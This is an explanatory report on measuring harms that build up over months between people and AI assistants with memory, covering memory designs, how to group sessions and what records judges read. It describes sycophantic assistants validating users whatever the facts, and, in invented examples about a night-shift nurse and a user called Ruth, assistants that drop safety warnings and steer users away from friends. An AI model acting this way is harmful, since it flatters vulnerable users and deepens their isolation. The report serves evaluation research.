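# Measuring the Safety of Long Relationships Between People and AI Assistants That Remember Them

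## Harms that build up over weeks, and how assistants remember

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which writes each reply by continuing the text it is given. People use assistants for work and errands, and some also use them for company and emotional support, returning to the same one for months. Developers mostly test safety by sending the model a single message or a short scripted exchange and grading the answer. This works well for detecting dangerous instructions in a reply, but badly for detecting harms that take weeks to form, such as when a person comes to depend on the assistant, sees less of other people, or slowly stops treating a risky habit as risky.

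Harms that build up over weeks must be scored over a longer unit than a single reply. A *session* is one continuous stretch of use, which ends when the user stops for a while or opens a new chat. A *relationship* is a series of sessions that an evaluator decides to score as one unit; the term does not imply that the assistant feels anything. A *relationship-level metric* is a score computed over the whole series, and the *judge* who assigns it may be a person or another language model. When an assistant remembers earlier sessions, a judge cannot assess its part in each session separately.

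### How an assistant carries information between sessions

An assistant remembers a user between sessions through text that the service keeps in a *memory store* outside the language model. Conversations do not change the model itself. When the user sends a message, software selects some of the stored text, called the *retrieved memory*, and gives it to the model along with the current session. The model has no other information about the user's past.

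The simplest stores hold saved facts, which are short statements the user has usually asked the assistant to keep. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car." A summary is a broader description of the user that a background process condenses from many sessions. Search leaves old chats unchanged and retrieves passages that seem relevant. An assistant can also write notes for itself, in files or entries that it adds to and revises during a conversation.

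Suppose someone who has used an assistant for two months asks it one Friday, "Should I go to Sam's party tonight?" For each form of memory, the table gives an invented example of the text that might be placed before that question.

| Form of memory | Where the text comes from | What the model might read first |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | The user once asked the assistant to remember it | The user finds parties tiring. |
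| Summary | A background process condensed two months of chats | The user went through a breakup in spring, sleeps badly and prefers quiet evenings at home. |
| Search over past chats | Software matched "Sam" and "party" to a chat three weeks old | Nobody at Sam's talked to me. I left early and felt better once I was chatting here. |
| Notes the assistant writes | The assistant made an entry and later revised it | Friends: Sam. Last party went badly. Has turned down two invitations since. |

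The first three give the model a reason to recommend staying in. Only the note records a change over time, and it could support either answer.

Commercial assistants mix these forms, and the mixture keeps changing. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. Saved memories were introduced in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, and mostly after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on the chat history and needs no such cue. The June 2026 release builds the whole memory system on that process, which also updates old entries. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed in August to say that the user went. According to the late October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats,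 saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to help, rather than searching the history for every reply. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details.

Claude comes closest to an assistant that keeps its own notes. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as a set of topics that Claude saves as the user chats, so a change to a deadline in one conversation carries over to the next. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Paid users can also have Claude search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Each search appears as a step in the chat.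 A few organizations still have an older design, in which Claude refreshes one summary every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. Unless the user opts in, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health to memory, but Anthropic describes no matching limit on chat search. This default matters a good deal for emotional harms, because a user's low moods may be missing from the saved topics but still present in the chats.

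Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* distinguishes two layers of Gemini's memory. The Keep Activity setting saves chats, and a memory feature that requires this setting builds a profile of the user from them. Subscribers can also opt in to connecting Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search as further sources. In November 2026 Google began rolling out an editable summary of the profile, officially for adult subscribers in the United States. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the United States.

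Two answers that OpenAI published to demonstrate the new system show how memory changes a reply. Both respond to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore. The answer without memory suggests the usual sights and food courts. The answer with memory suggests a day of wildlife photography and, for the first night, restaurants that take reservations, because this user dislikes cramped solo seating. That is good service for one trip, but nobody could tell from the reply whether it would still be good service as the two-hundredth suggestion to avoid crowded places.

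### Dependence, isolation and normalization

A *relational harm* is an adverse outcome that arises within or through a person's relationship with the AI. In each of the invented examples below, a reasonable judge would pass every reply.

*Emotional dependence* means that a person has come to need the assistant for comfort or reassurance, and copes or decides less well without it. Researchers who code chat logs look for a related pattern, emotional overreliance, in which the reliance has become compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. For example, in the first week a man asks for a breathing exercise before a presentation. By the fourth week he goes over each day with the assistant before bed, and the replies are warm and sensible. In the eighth he pastes in a text from his sister, asks how to answer it, and gets a tactful draft. Someone who read only that exchange could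 not tell that he used to write to his sister unaided, or that he now asks about nearly every message he sends.

*Isolation* is a withdrawal from other people that accompanies use of the assistant, whether or not the assistant caused it. The person may see others less or only confide in them less. In the example of Sam's party, telling a tired person that it is fine to stay home is decent advice each time. But after ten invitations in three months, the friends have stopped asking, and the memory store contains a well-supported preference for quiet evenings that the assistant's own advice helped to produce. Flattery can also contribute to isolation. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, a trade-press summary of research published in June 2026, reports that sycophantic systems, which agree with users and validate them whatever the facts, make users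 more convinced that they are right and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

*Normalization* is a gradual shift in which the user, the assistant or both come to treat behavior they once saw as risky as ordinary. For example, a nurse asks in March whether she can safely drive home after a twelve-hour night shift, and the assistant advises her to nap first or take a taxi. A week later she says she drove and was fine. The assistant says it is glad and suggests the nap again. In April she asks for podcasts for the drive and gets a list. In May she wants to fit a gym class into her mornings, and the assistant, which has stored "drives home after night shifts" in its memory, plans a timetable around the commute. Recommending podcasts is a reasonable response to her request, but by May neither she nor the assistant treats driving while exhausted as a danger, and the stored entry records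 her habit without the warning.

In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) arrange some of these harms in a five-stage progression: instrumental use, attributing thoughts and feelings to the system, adapting one's behavior to its perceived social role, emotional attachment that extends into daily life, and displacement of human relationships. They illustrate the progression with generated messages that each look acceptable on their own. The stages are useful for a planner, such as the one they build and test in simulation, but should be used cautiously for scoring. They place attachment before displacement, while a person may withdraw from friends without much attachment to the assistant, or become attached and keep every friend. They also leave out normalization of risky behavior. These are reasons to score the three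 harms separately.

### Scoring a reply, a conversation or a relationship

A reply-level score covers one message from the assistant, usually together with the message it answers. A judge working this way can catch a dangerous instruction, a false medical claim or a cruel remark, and can check many thousands of replies with little effort, but would pass the podcasts and the timetable. Help Net Security compares the general problem to slow computer intrusions, in which the attacker keeps each action too small to notice and the whole sequence gets through. Training has the same gap, because the human raters whose preferences shape a model also score single responses.

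A conversation-level score covers one whole session, so the judge can see the order in which things happen and whether they persist. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues published in JMIR Mental Health in April 2026, describes one such test, Psychosis-bench, which runs a model through 12-turn scenarios. At each turn, a judge model rates from 0 to 2 how far the reply confirms a delusion (0 if it grounds the user in reality, 1 if it perpetuates the delusion, 2 if it amplifies it). The judge also rates in a similar way how far the reply enables harm, and notes any safety intervention. The resulting curve shows when the model's replies began to get worse and whether they improved again. Because it covers only one session, the curve can't show whether the user had much the same conversation on each of the previous thirty nights.

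To catch harms that build up over weeks, the judge needs a relationship-level score, which covers the whole series of conversations. The judge can then notice that the bedtime chats have doubled in length, that the user stopped mentioning three friends during the second month, or that the warning about tired driving appeared twice in March and never again. But the judge has far more to read, and an average over hundreds of replies can hide the one that might have killed someone, so this score should supplement reply-level checks, not replace them. Morrin and colleagues likewise keep end-point checks, which grade a final response, for acute hazards. The judge also can't see life outside the chat, so it can't tell whether a user who no longer mentions her friends has stopped seeing them or has just stopped talking about them.

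### The case that risk accumulates

The viewpoint by Morrin and colleagues gives the fullest account of why gradual harm should matter to people who test assistants. Starting from clinical concerns, they write that a minority of users seem to drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. Harm can also take quieter forms, such as compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from human contact and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. None of these harms requires an overtly unsafe reply. From this they infer that risk often builds up gradually, with no single turning point for a test to find. They compare grading only the output to running an alcohol program only for people who are already visibly jaundiced.

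The viewpoint also criticizes how assistants are tested. Many multi-turn evaluations use 5 turns, which keeps annotation reliable and costs low, but the viewpoint contends that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI published a longer test, of 40 turns, in October 2025. The share of desirable responses from the August version of its GPT-5 model fell as the conversation grew, while the October version held steadier. Anthropic published a test in December that apparently had 15 turns, but reported only overall figures. The viewpoint recommends that evaluators assess whole dialogues, report results turn by turn, and calibrate short tests against long, realistic ones. It adds that transcripts will never be enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

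The article is an argument by clinicians and researchers and presents no new data. Its human evidence consists largely of clinical impressions and publicly reported tragedies, including the suicide of a 16-year-old in California after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Such cases come to light because they ended badly, so they cannot establish how common the pattern is or how often heavy use was a symptom of an existing illness. The authors know this and call for clinical surveillance that would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". Some of them also have a stake in the methods the article discusses. Au Yeung is the first author of Psychosis-bench and clinical lead at the company Nuraxi. Agnew is clinical lead at the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs a platform for such tests, though the article criticizes that platform.

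Long use can be dangerous even if the risk per exchange never rises. If every exchange carries the same 0.2% chance of tipping a vulnerable user into crisis, the chance of a crisis is about 1% over 5 exchanges and about 63% over 500. A tester could discover this danger by running a 5-turn test often enough. The view that harms accumulate requires a stronger claim, that the chance itself rises as the user's beliefs, the assistant's replies and the retrieved memory reinforce one another. In that case, a short test samples only the safe beginning, however often it is repeated. The case reports fit either explanation. OpenAI's falling curve favors the stronger claim, but it measures an older model's replies within a single conversation, not what happened to users. Picano and Niyato's simulation assumes that the chance of the next step depends on the stage already reached, so it provides no evidence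 that this is true.

If the stronger claim is right, the remedy in the viewpoint probably does not go far enough, because its basic unit is the dialogue, preferably one longer than five turns. A user whose assistant has memory may hold sixty short, unremarkable dialogues in two months, while a few lines in the memory store carry the build-up of harm from one to the next.

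## Deciding what counts as one relationship

Before scoring a relationship, an evaluator must decide which sessions belong to it, and that decision alone can change the result from a pass to a fail. Suppose one account on a companion app holds 40 sessions, 20 with a character named Nora and 20 with a character named Felix. A judge finds signs of emotional dependence in 12 of the 40 sessions, all with Nora. The company updated its model halfway through the Nora sessions, and the signs appear in 2 of the ten before the update and in all ten after it.

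| Unit | Sessions with signs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The account | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The person with Nora | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| The person with Nora since the update | 10 of 10 | 100% |

An evaluator that flags every relationship scoring 50% or more would flag this user when scoring by character but not when scoring by account, even though the judge reads each session the same way in both cases. The harmless Felix sessions lower the account score, and the user could lower it further by chatting with Felix more often, without needing Nora any less.

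The narrowest unit isn't necessarily the most accurate. Suppose another user's 40 sessions each have a 30% chance of showing signs, whatever the character or model version. The chance that at least half of the 40 sessions show signs is less than 1%. If the sessions are split by character and version into four groups of ten, each group has a 15% chance of reaching 50%, and the chance that at least one does is about 48%. An evaluator who keeps trying groups until one reaches 50% will therefore flag almost half of such users by luck. A given group would show signs in all ten sessions by luck only about six times in a million, so the Nora record does need explaining. The evaluator should choose the unit before seeing any scores and have a reason for the choice.

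### The candidate units

The account is the easiest unit because services already record when each account opened and which sessions belong to it. But a family may share one account, and one person may have two. An account also combines everything its owner does with the assistant, so 200 recipe requests can make 20 nights of distressed conversation hard to detect.

Harm happens to people, so the most natural unit is the person, across all their accounts and devices. Aalto University describes a study that took this approach. Its researchers compared the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 active users of Replika, a companion app, in the year before and the year after each user first mentioned it. This was possible because the posting histories began before the users had the app, though a user may first mention Replika long after first talking to it. An AI company has no comparable record.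 To link one person's accounts, it would have to match emails, phone numbers or devices. Mistakes would merge strangers' private chats, and even correct matches would let the company track people across accounts when they are most vulnerable. An evaluator inside one company will usually have to treat each account as one person.

Users of companion apps mostly think in terms of characters, and there is some reason to score each person with each character separately. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of role-play companions and concluded that risk is shaped by the character's personality, the user's existing problems, such as depression or loneliness, and the pattern of risky exchanges. Sixteen interviews can't show how much the character matters. The team then built a platform for a 14-day study with 102 people and gave each character its own long-term memory,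 which shows that software can also keep the relationships separate by character.

General assistants have no such clear divisions. Focus' *Горе, ревнощі та відторгнення*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report, describes Aya, a Japanese woman who used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and developed feelings for a character called Ren. They talked daily for almost a year. To test the relationship, she created a second character, Mia, and asked Ren to start a romance with Mia. Ren showed interest, which Aya took as a betrayal, and after the break-up the chatbot began to call itself Rei. All three names existed only in the chat text, so an evaluator would have to read the chats to infer where one relationship ended and another began. Ren and Rei probably belong in one relationship, because the user and the history carried over, and because a judge who hadn't seen the break-up couldn't make sense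 of what came after.

Developers would most like to count each model version as a separate relationship, because the version is what they can change. The main defect of this method is that it restarts the count at every update. If updates come every two months, no relationship is recorded as lasting longer than two months, and a dependence that takes six months to form is split across three records, each of which may look mild. Version labels are also a poor guide to what users experience. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of the Reddit forum of that name, reports that about 22% of the forum's discussions of models concerned a personality that seemed to drift while the version stayed the same.

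A relationship can be scored as one person paired with one memory store, which groups the sessions that can affect one another through the assistant. This is the right unit for studying what memory does, but its boundaries are unclear. One account may have several stores, for instance when a service keeps a project's chats separate from the rest, and a store that draws on Gmail contains text that didn't come from any session. Users also remember earlier sessions themselves, whatever the memory settings.

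### When an update feels like an ending

The best evidence that an account can continue after a relationship has ended comes from two product changes. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, an announced change that reportedly made the chatbot colder. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied both events in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* and Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) describe the method. The team collected 54,861 posts from the two products' Reddit forums, covering the 30 days before and after each change. A language model classified each post's sentiment and emotion, and marked whether the writer described the AI as changed or lost, spoke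 of losing a friend or partner, mentioned mental health, or wanted the old version back. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand.

Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. According to Infobae, the Replika figure stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days, and sadness was the main emotion. The ChatGPT figure peaked immediately and fell faster, and the posts showed more anger and surprise. Some users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Posts about losing a friend or partner were more than ten times as likely as others to mention mental-health concerns. An evaluator who treated each account as one relationship would have missed the endings these users described.

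The team also ran seven surveys with a total of 1,452 people, partly to find out whether the posts expressed more than a customer's irritation. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favorite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. They did not expect to feel noticeably more disappointment over the companion. This supports the reading that users feared losing a relationship, although people are often poor at predicting how they will feel.

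This evidence doesn't show how many relationships an update ends. The percentages count posts, and angry users may post many times while contented users post nothing, so 38% of posts could come from a much smaller share of users. People who write on these forums choose to do so and, as Harvard Gazette notes, are more likely to be heavy users. The word "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion forums, adds that describing a relationship in public is a social act aimed at an audience. A member who reads fifty posts about grief may learn to describe a disappointment as grief. The two events also differed in several ways (the kind of product, what changed, and whether users had notice), so the comparison can't show which difference made the Replika reaction stronger.

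Other users treat an update as a change within a relationship that continues. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found people writing instructions for how the chatbot should behave so that they could keep the same companion after the model changed. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that users distinguish the companion from the infrastructure that runs it. Users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

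Since an update ends some relationships and not others, an evaluator should keep the whole record, mark the date of the update, and report separate scores for before and after it. For Nora, those scores are 20% and 100%, which is more informative than 60% overall or 100% with the earlier history left out. But the two scores are comparable only for people who kept using the assistant after the update. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes the case of a person who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update made the chatbot distant, this person felt rejected and left altogether. Someone like that adds no sessions to the new version's record, so a version that drives away the users it hurts most could score better than the one it replaced.

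### Hard cases

A mother and her teenage son may share an account. He asks about algebra at four in the afternoon, and she asks about her divorce at midnight. A judge who takes them for one person may see large mood swings. The assistant can make a similar mistake if its memory store supplies details of the divorce while it is helping the son with his homework. If names, times and writing style clearly distinguish the two people, the evaluator can score two relationships. If not, it is better to exclude the account and report how many accounts were excluded for this reason.

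When someone uses several assistants, the record from any one of them understates their total use. A man might confide in a companion app every night and have ChatGPT write his texts to friends by day, and neither record alone would look alarming. Switching is a worse problem, because a user who moves to a rival service can't be told apart from one who has recovered from dependence in the first service's records. Some users even try to continue the relationship outside the commercial apps. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some were trying to build their own copies of GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Unless evaluators ask users what other assistants they use, they can accurately label the score only as dependence on this service, not on AI in general.

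Long gaps raise the question of when a relationship is over. Human relationships often end in a recognizable way, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the absence of natural endpoints among the traits that may make these products harmful. A silence can mean that the user has recovered, or only that a phone broke or a subscription lapsed, two of the causes of sudden loss that *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes. The company may also fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and users filled Reddit with distress at the prospect of losing their characters, according to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*, which cites the same Guardian report. Statisticians call a record censored when observation begins after the true start or stops before the true end, and most of these records will be censored at one end or both. The choice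 of unit hardly matters for some very short records, such as the transcripts that Replika and Character.AI users have donated to research, which span a median of 0.1 days.

Splitting a relationship at every gap of, say, 30 days is simple but can mislead. Someone who chats every night in January and February, stops until July and then resumes at the same pace would appear in July as a new user with alarmingly intense habits. If the same companion and memory store are still there, the evaluator should treat the July sessions as part of the old relationship, mark the gap, and avoid counting the weeks without use as weeks without harm. In the study by Deng and colleagues, participants used companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Some of those who had started out more depressed, lonely or anxious had worse depressive symptoms after the break. Everyone had used a companion, so the study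 can't show that stopping was the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who has stopped is doing well.

Wiping the memory store erases the assistant's stored information about the user but doesn't change the user's habits. A woman who has asked for reassurance every night for three months will probably ask again tonight. The relationship therefore continues for the purpose of scoring dependence, with the wipe recorded as an event. A study of what memory contributes would start a new unit at the wipe, because nothing from before it can reach the model through the store.

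Chats that a user keeps out of memory also belong in the person's record but not in the memory unit, since they can't shape later replies through the store. They may well be the most revealing part of the record, because people have reason to hide what troubles them most. If the service deletes these chats quickly or bars evaluators from reading them, the score covers only what the user was willing to have remembered, and whoever publishes it should state that.

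In role-play, a declaration of love may be a line in a story. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who played a prince with a female knight as his protector. When he noticed that the story was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, he uninstalled the app. He then felt empty, although he knew that the knight was "just lines of code". A judge shouldn't treat what the prince says as what the man believes, but the hours he spent, his difficulty in stopping and his remarks outside the story are evidence about the man himself. An evaluator also shouldn't exclude role-play sessions in advance because they are fiction. Antena 3 describes Martin, a Dane of about fifty, who began what he considered an interactive action story and gradually came to confide in one of its characters, Quinn. Without the early sessions, a judge would miss the change from playing to confiding.

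### What the law defines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses the word "relationship" to define the companion chatbots it covers. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The law excludes bots that serve only for customer service, productivity or similar work, video-game characters that can discuss little beyond the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it outside such exemptions. A general assistant that people also use for company could therefore qualify.

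The definition describes what a product can do and is too loose for counting relationships. The statute defines "operator" and "video game", but not "relationship" or "interaction". It does not settle whether a user with two characters has one relationship or two, or whether a relationship survives a model update or a year of silence. Its closest approach to a measure of time is a rule that operators must remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, but it doesn't specify how long a pause would end an interaction. The annual reports it requires from July 2027 count notices referring users to crisis services. Evaluators therefore can't take a unit for counting relationships from this law, although regulators don't need one to decide whether an app is a companion chatbot.

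### Matching the unit to the decision

Evaluators can change what they count as one relationship after sessions have been judged, if the service stores the right labels. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a companion system designed to attach separate identifiers to the person, the companion, the session and the policy settings in force. With these labels, plus one for the model version and one for the memory store, evaluators can regroup the sessions without having a judge read them again. So far the system has been tried only in a month-long pilot with two participants, one of them Verì himself, and some parts of it don't yet record every identifier.

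Because the labels make regrouping easy, evaluators could try different groupings until one gives a convenient score. They can prevent this by choosing the unit that someone might change in response to the result, and writing down that choice before scoring.

| Decision that the score informs | Unit | Result in the Nora and Felix example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to offer this person support | The person, or the account as a stand-in, flagged on the highest character score | Flagged, at 60% |
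| Whether to redesign a character | The person with that character, compared over many users | Nora 60%, Felix 0% |
| Whether to reverse a model update | The person with one character, split at the update, compared over many users | Nora 20% before, 100% after |
| Whether to change how memory works | The person with one memory store | 60% for Nora if each character has its own store, 30% if they share one |

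The decision about support uses the highest character score because the Felix sessions would cancel out the trouble with Nora in an account-wide average. But scoring the characters separately again makes a flag by chance more likely. The user whose sessions all carry the same 30% chance of showing signs would have about a 9% chance of a flag from at least one character, compared with less than 1% for the whole account. A 9% rate of false alarms is probably acceptable if a flag leads to gently asking how the person is doing. If it leads the company to suspend the account, the evaluator should require more sessions or a higher threshold, because a mistake would take away a companion the person was using safely.

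## Deciding what the judge reads: chat logs, stored memories and summaries

After deciding which sessions form a relationship, an evaluator assembles the *record*, which is everything the judge receives about that relationship. It may be the full chat logs, the logs plus *snapshots* (dated, read-only copies of the memory store), or the logs plus the memory retrieved for each reply. Some evaluators may have only the memory store or a summary prepared for the judge. Whether a relationship passes can depend on which of these records the judge reads.

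### One user, five sessions

Ruth is an invented user who talks to an assistant every couple of weeks.

| Date | What Ruth writes | What the assistant does | Memory store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | She skipped Tom's birthday because her ex would be there. | Sympathizes and suggests seeing Tom another day. | Nothing added |
| 14 March | She let a call from Priya ring out. Explaining everything again is tiring, and it's easier here. | Listens, then suggests a short text to Priya. | "Finds it tiring to explain problems to friends; easier here." |
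| 29 March | She wants an excuse to miss a weekend with Tom and Priya, who would only ask how she is. | Drafts a polite excuse. | A background process rewrites the entry as "Prefers to talk things over with me." |
| 11 April | She has quarreled with her boss. Should she ring Priya or go through it here? | Suggests going through it here first. | No change |
| 27 April | She has had a bad day. | Offers to talk for as long as she likes. | No change |

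The software gave the model the rewritten line before its replies on 11 and 27 April. Each record supports a different verdict.

| Record | Verdict it supports | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Ruth avoided her friends three times in a month, and the assistant stopped steering her back to them. | Why the advice changed |
| Logs and dated snapshots | In the same weeks, a remark about being tired became a general preference. | Whether the model had that line when it replied |
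| Logs and retrieved memory | The model had the line in front of it when it suggested talking here instead of ringing Priya. | When the line entered the store, and what it replaced |
| Memory store alone, 27 April | Ruth likes talking to the assistant. There is no sign of isolation. | Tom, Priya and everything Ruth missed |
| Summary for the judge: "Ruth discussed work stress and social plans. The assistant was supportive." | Pass | Whatever the writer thought unimportant |

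The logs are the best single record because they contain what Ruth wrote, but they don't show why the assistant responded as it did. The assistant pointed Ruth toward Priya on 14 March but not on 11 April. With only the logs, a judge could attribute the difference to a model update, chance or the way Ruth phrased her question.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case of the same difficulty. In one of its synthetic chat histories, a user's budgeting app works with one bank and an acquaintance's app works with another. When the researchers asked for the user's bank, six of seven memory systems named the acquaintance's. By supplying better evidence one step at a time, they traced this wrong answer to three different stages: what the system had stored, what its search returned, and how the model used what it was given. The answer alone would not have shown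 which stage was at fault.

Snapshots show what the store contained on a given date, but weekly snapshots miss any entry added and deleted between copies. Retrieved memory is more closely tied to the reply, because it is what the assistant was given when it wrote that reply. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the incoming message, the retrieved memory and the reply, and its verdicts agreed with human annotators' on about 91% of 855 cases. This is encouraging for single replies by office assistants, which is what they tested, but it does not show that a judge can read a whole relationship as reliably. Showing that a line in the retrieved memory changed the reply also requires a comparison with a reply written without that line.

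The memory store is the weakest of these records on its own, because the system being judged wrote it. The entry "Prefers to talk things over with me" would fit Ruth, but it would fit equally well for a woman who sees her friends every weekend and uses the assistant to plan her week. The entry is good evidence of what the assistant was working from, but a judge can learn little about Ruth from it.

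Real entries have the same weakness. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. One entry described a user as lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another said that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. A judge would need to see what those people actually wrote. Users appear to have chosen very little of this evidence themselves, since the researchers found no request to remember anything in 96% of cases. However, they searched for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently.

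### What memory leaves out or changes

Most of what a person says is never stored in memory. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, about one message in eleven led to a memory entry, and they had picked conversations with at least one entry, so the share across all chats must be lower. About half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded something the user wanted and only 14% an emotion. This may be sensible for an assistant, because a preference is more likely than a bad mood to be useful next month. But a judge looking for low mood over several weeks needs the messages about mood that weren't stored.

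Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar skew in ChatGPT data from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Among conversations that disclosed health information, 16% were mainly about symptoms and 8% about stigmatized conditions, a category that includes mental health. Among memory entries with health information, the figures were 4% and 5%. These shares are rough because the model that labeled the entries gave contradictory labels to more than a fifth of them. It labeled 41% of all entries as containing health information, but gave 82% of all entries a risk score meant for text without personal health data.

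To measure exactly how much a store has lost, researchers need to know in advance what it should contain. They know this in benchmarks, where they plant the facts themselves, but not in donated chats. Zhu and colleagues planted facts in the first eight sessions of synthetic histories, continued each history to session 50, and then checked what remained. They also changed some facts repeatedly and asked for the current version. The table gives results for five of their ten memory systems, each run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

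| How the system remembers | Facts missing at session 50 (Luna / Haiku) | Changed facts answered with a wrong version (Luna / Haiku) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the original chats | 0% / 0% | 54% / 56% |
| Edits its own notes | 9% / 1% | 6% / 4% |
| Extracts separate facts (Mem0) | 8% / 24% | 35% / 22% |
| Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% / 60% | 13% / 35% |
| Keeps the latest session and summarizes the rest | 97% / 88% | 4% / 13% |

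These results come from stress tests, so they don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude would fail. The two systems that summarize had to keep their summaries to about 2% of the history's length, and each changed fact went through 24 versions. Still, both kinds of store can mislead someone judging a relationship from them. A store that rewrites itself can lose most of what a person said in the early sessions, which a judge needs as a baseline, while one that keeps everything often returns the wrong version of a fact that has changed.

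*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that loss can also set in within weeks. It tested memory designs on six invented users. In one design, a model maintained a summary of fixed size, and recall of early material fell from 96% after three weeks to 72% after nine because newer material pushed the older out. A design that stored facts without a size limit, each with its source, reached 90% at nine weeks. Questions that depended on memory entries written with mistakes failed 24% of the time, compared with 2% for clean entries. Spencer distributes the best-performing design as free software, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. When the most accurate design was wrong, it gave a specific false detail 94% of the time and hardly ever said that it lacked the information, so evaluators should not rely only on asking an assistant what it knows about a user.

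Outdated entries mislead a judge in either direction. If Ruth's store still contained "sees Priya on Thursdays" from last autumn, she would appear to have company every week. If she started seeing Priya again in May, the April line would make her look more withdrawn than she is. Updating old entries, as OpenAI now has ChatGPT do, helps the assistant but can make the record less useful to a judge, because a store that contains only current facts doesn't show what changed. The evaluator needs the old entry, the new entry and the date the new one replaced the old.

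Summaries can also merge separate events into something nobody said. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, two emails gave two employees' severance payments as £15,000 and £25,000. A summary turned these into a range for European staff, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. Similarly, Ruth had avoided an ex, a tiring phone call and an awkward weekend, and the summary in her store replaced the three situations with one trait. Zaman and Hoque describe entries in which a passing complaint becomes a lasting condition, such as a "persistent" cough, but they don't count how often this happens.

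Most memory entries look faithful when checked one at a time. A judge model used by Dash and colleagues rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated low only because the judge couldn't see files the user had uploaded. The high ratings may also be too high, because the history the judge read included earlier memory entries, so an error copied from one entry into the next could count as well supported. A memory store can also mislead even if every entry in it is true. For example, "Prefers to talk things over with me" is arguably a fair paraphrase of what Ruth said on 14 March.

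Users change the evidence as well. According to The Decoder, people can correct an entry in ChatGPT's memory summary or choose "Don't mention this again". Suppose that in May Ruth finds the line about her and deletes it. A judge who receives the June store will see nothing wrong, although the model had access to the line for weeks. The evaluator should at least record the date of the deletion and that the user made it, even where privacy rules require removing the text. A judge shouldn't infer much from the deletion itself, because Ruth may have found the line untrue, embarrassing or just badly worded.

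### Long histories and known outcomes

If stores are unreliable, the judge can be given all the logs instead. This now works well for simple questions about a history of moderate length. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 94% of questions about single facts when given all 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly answered 97%.

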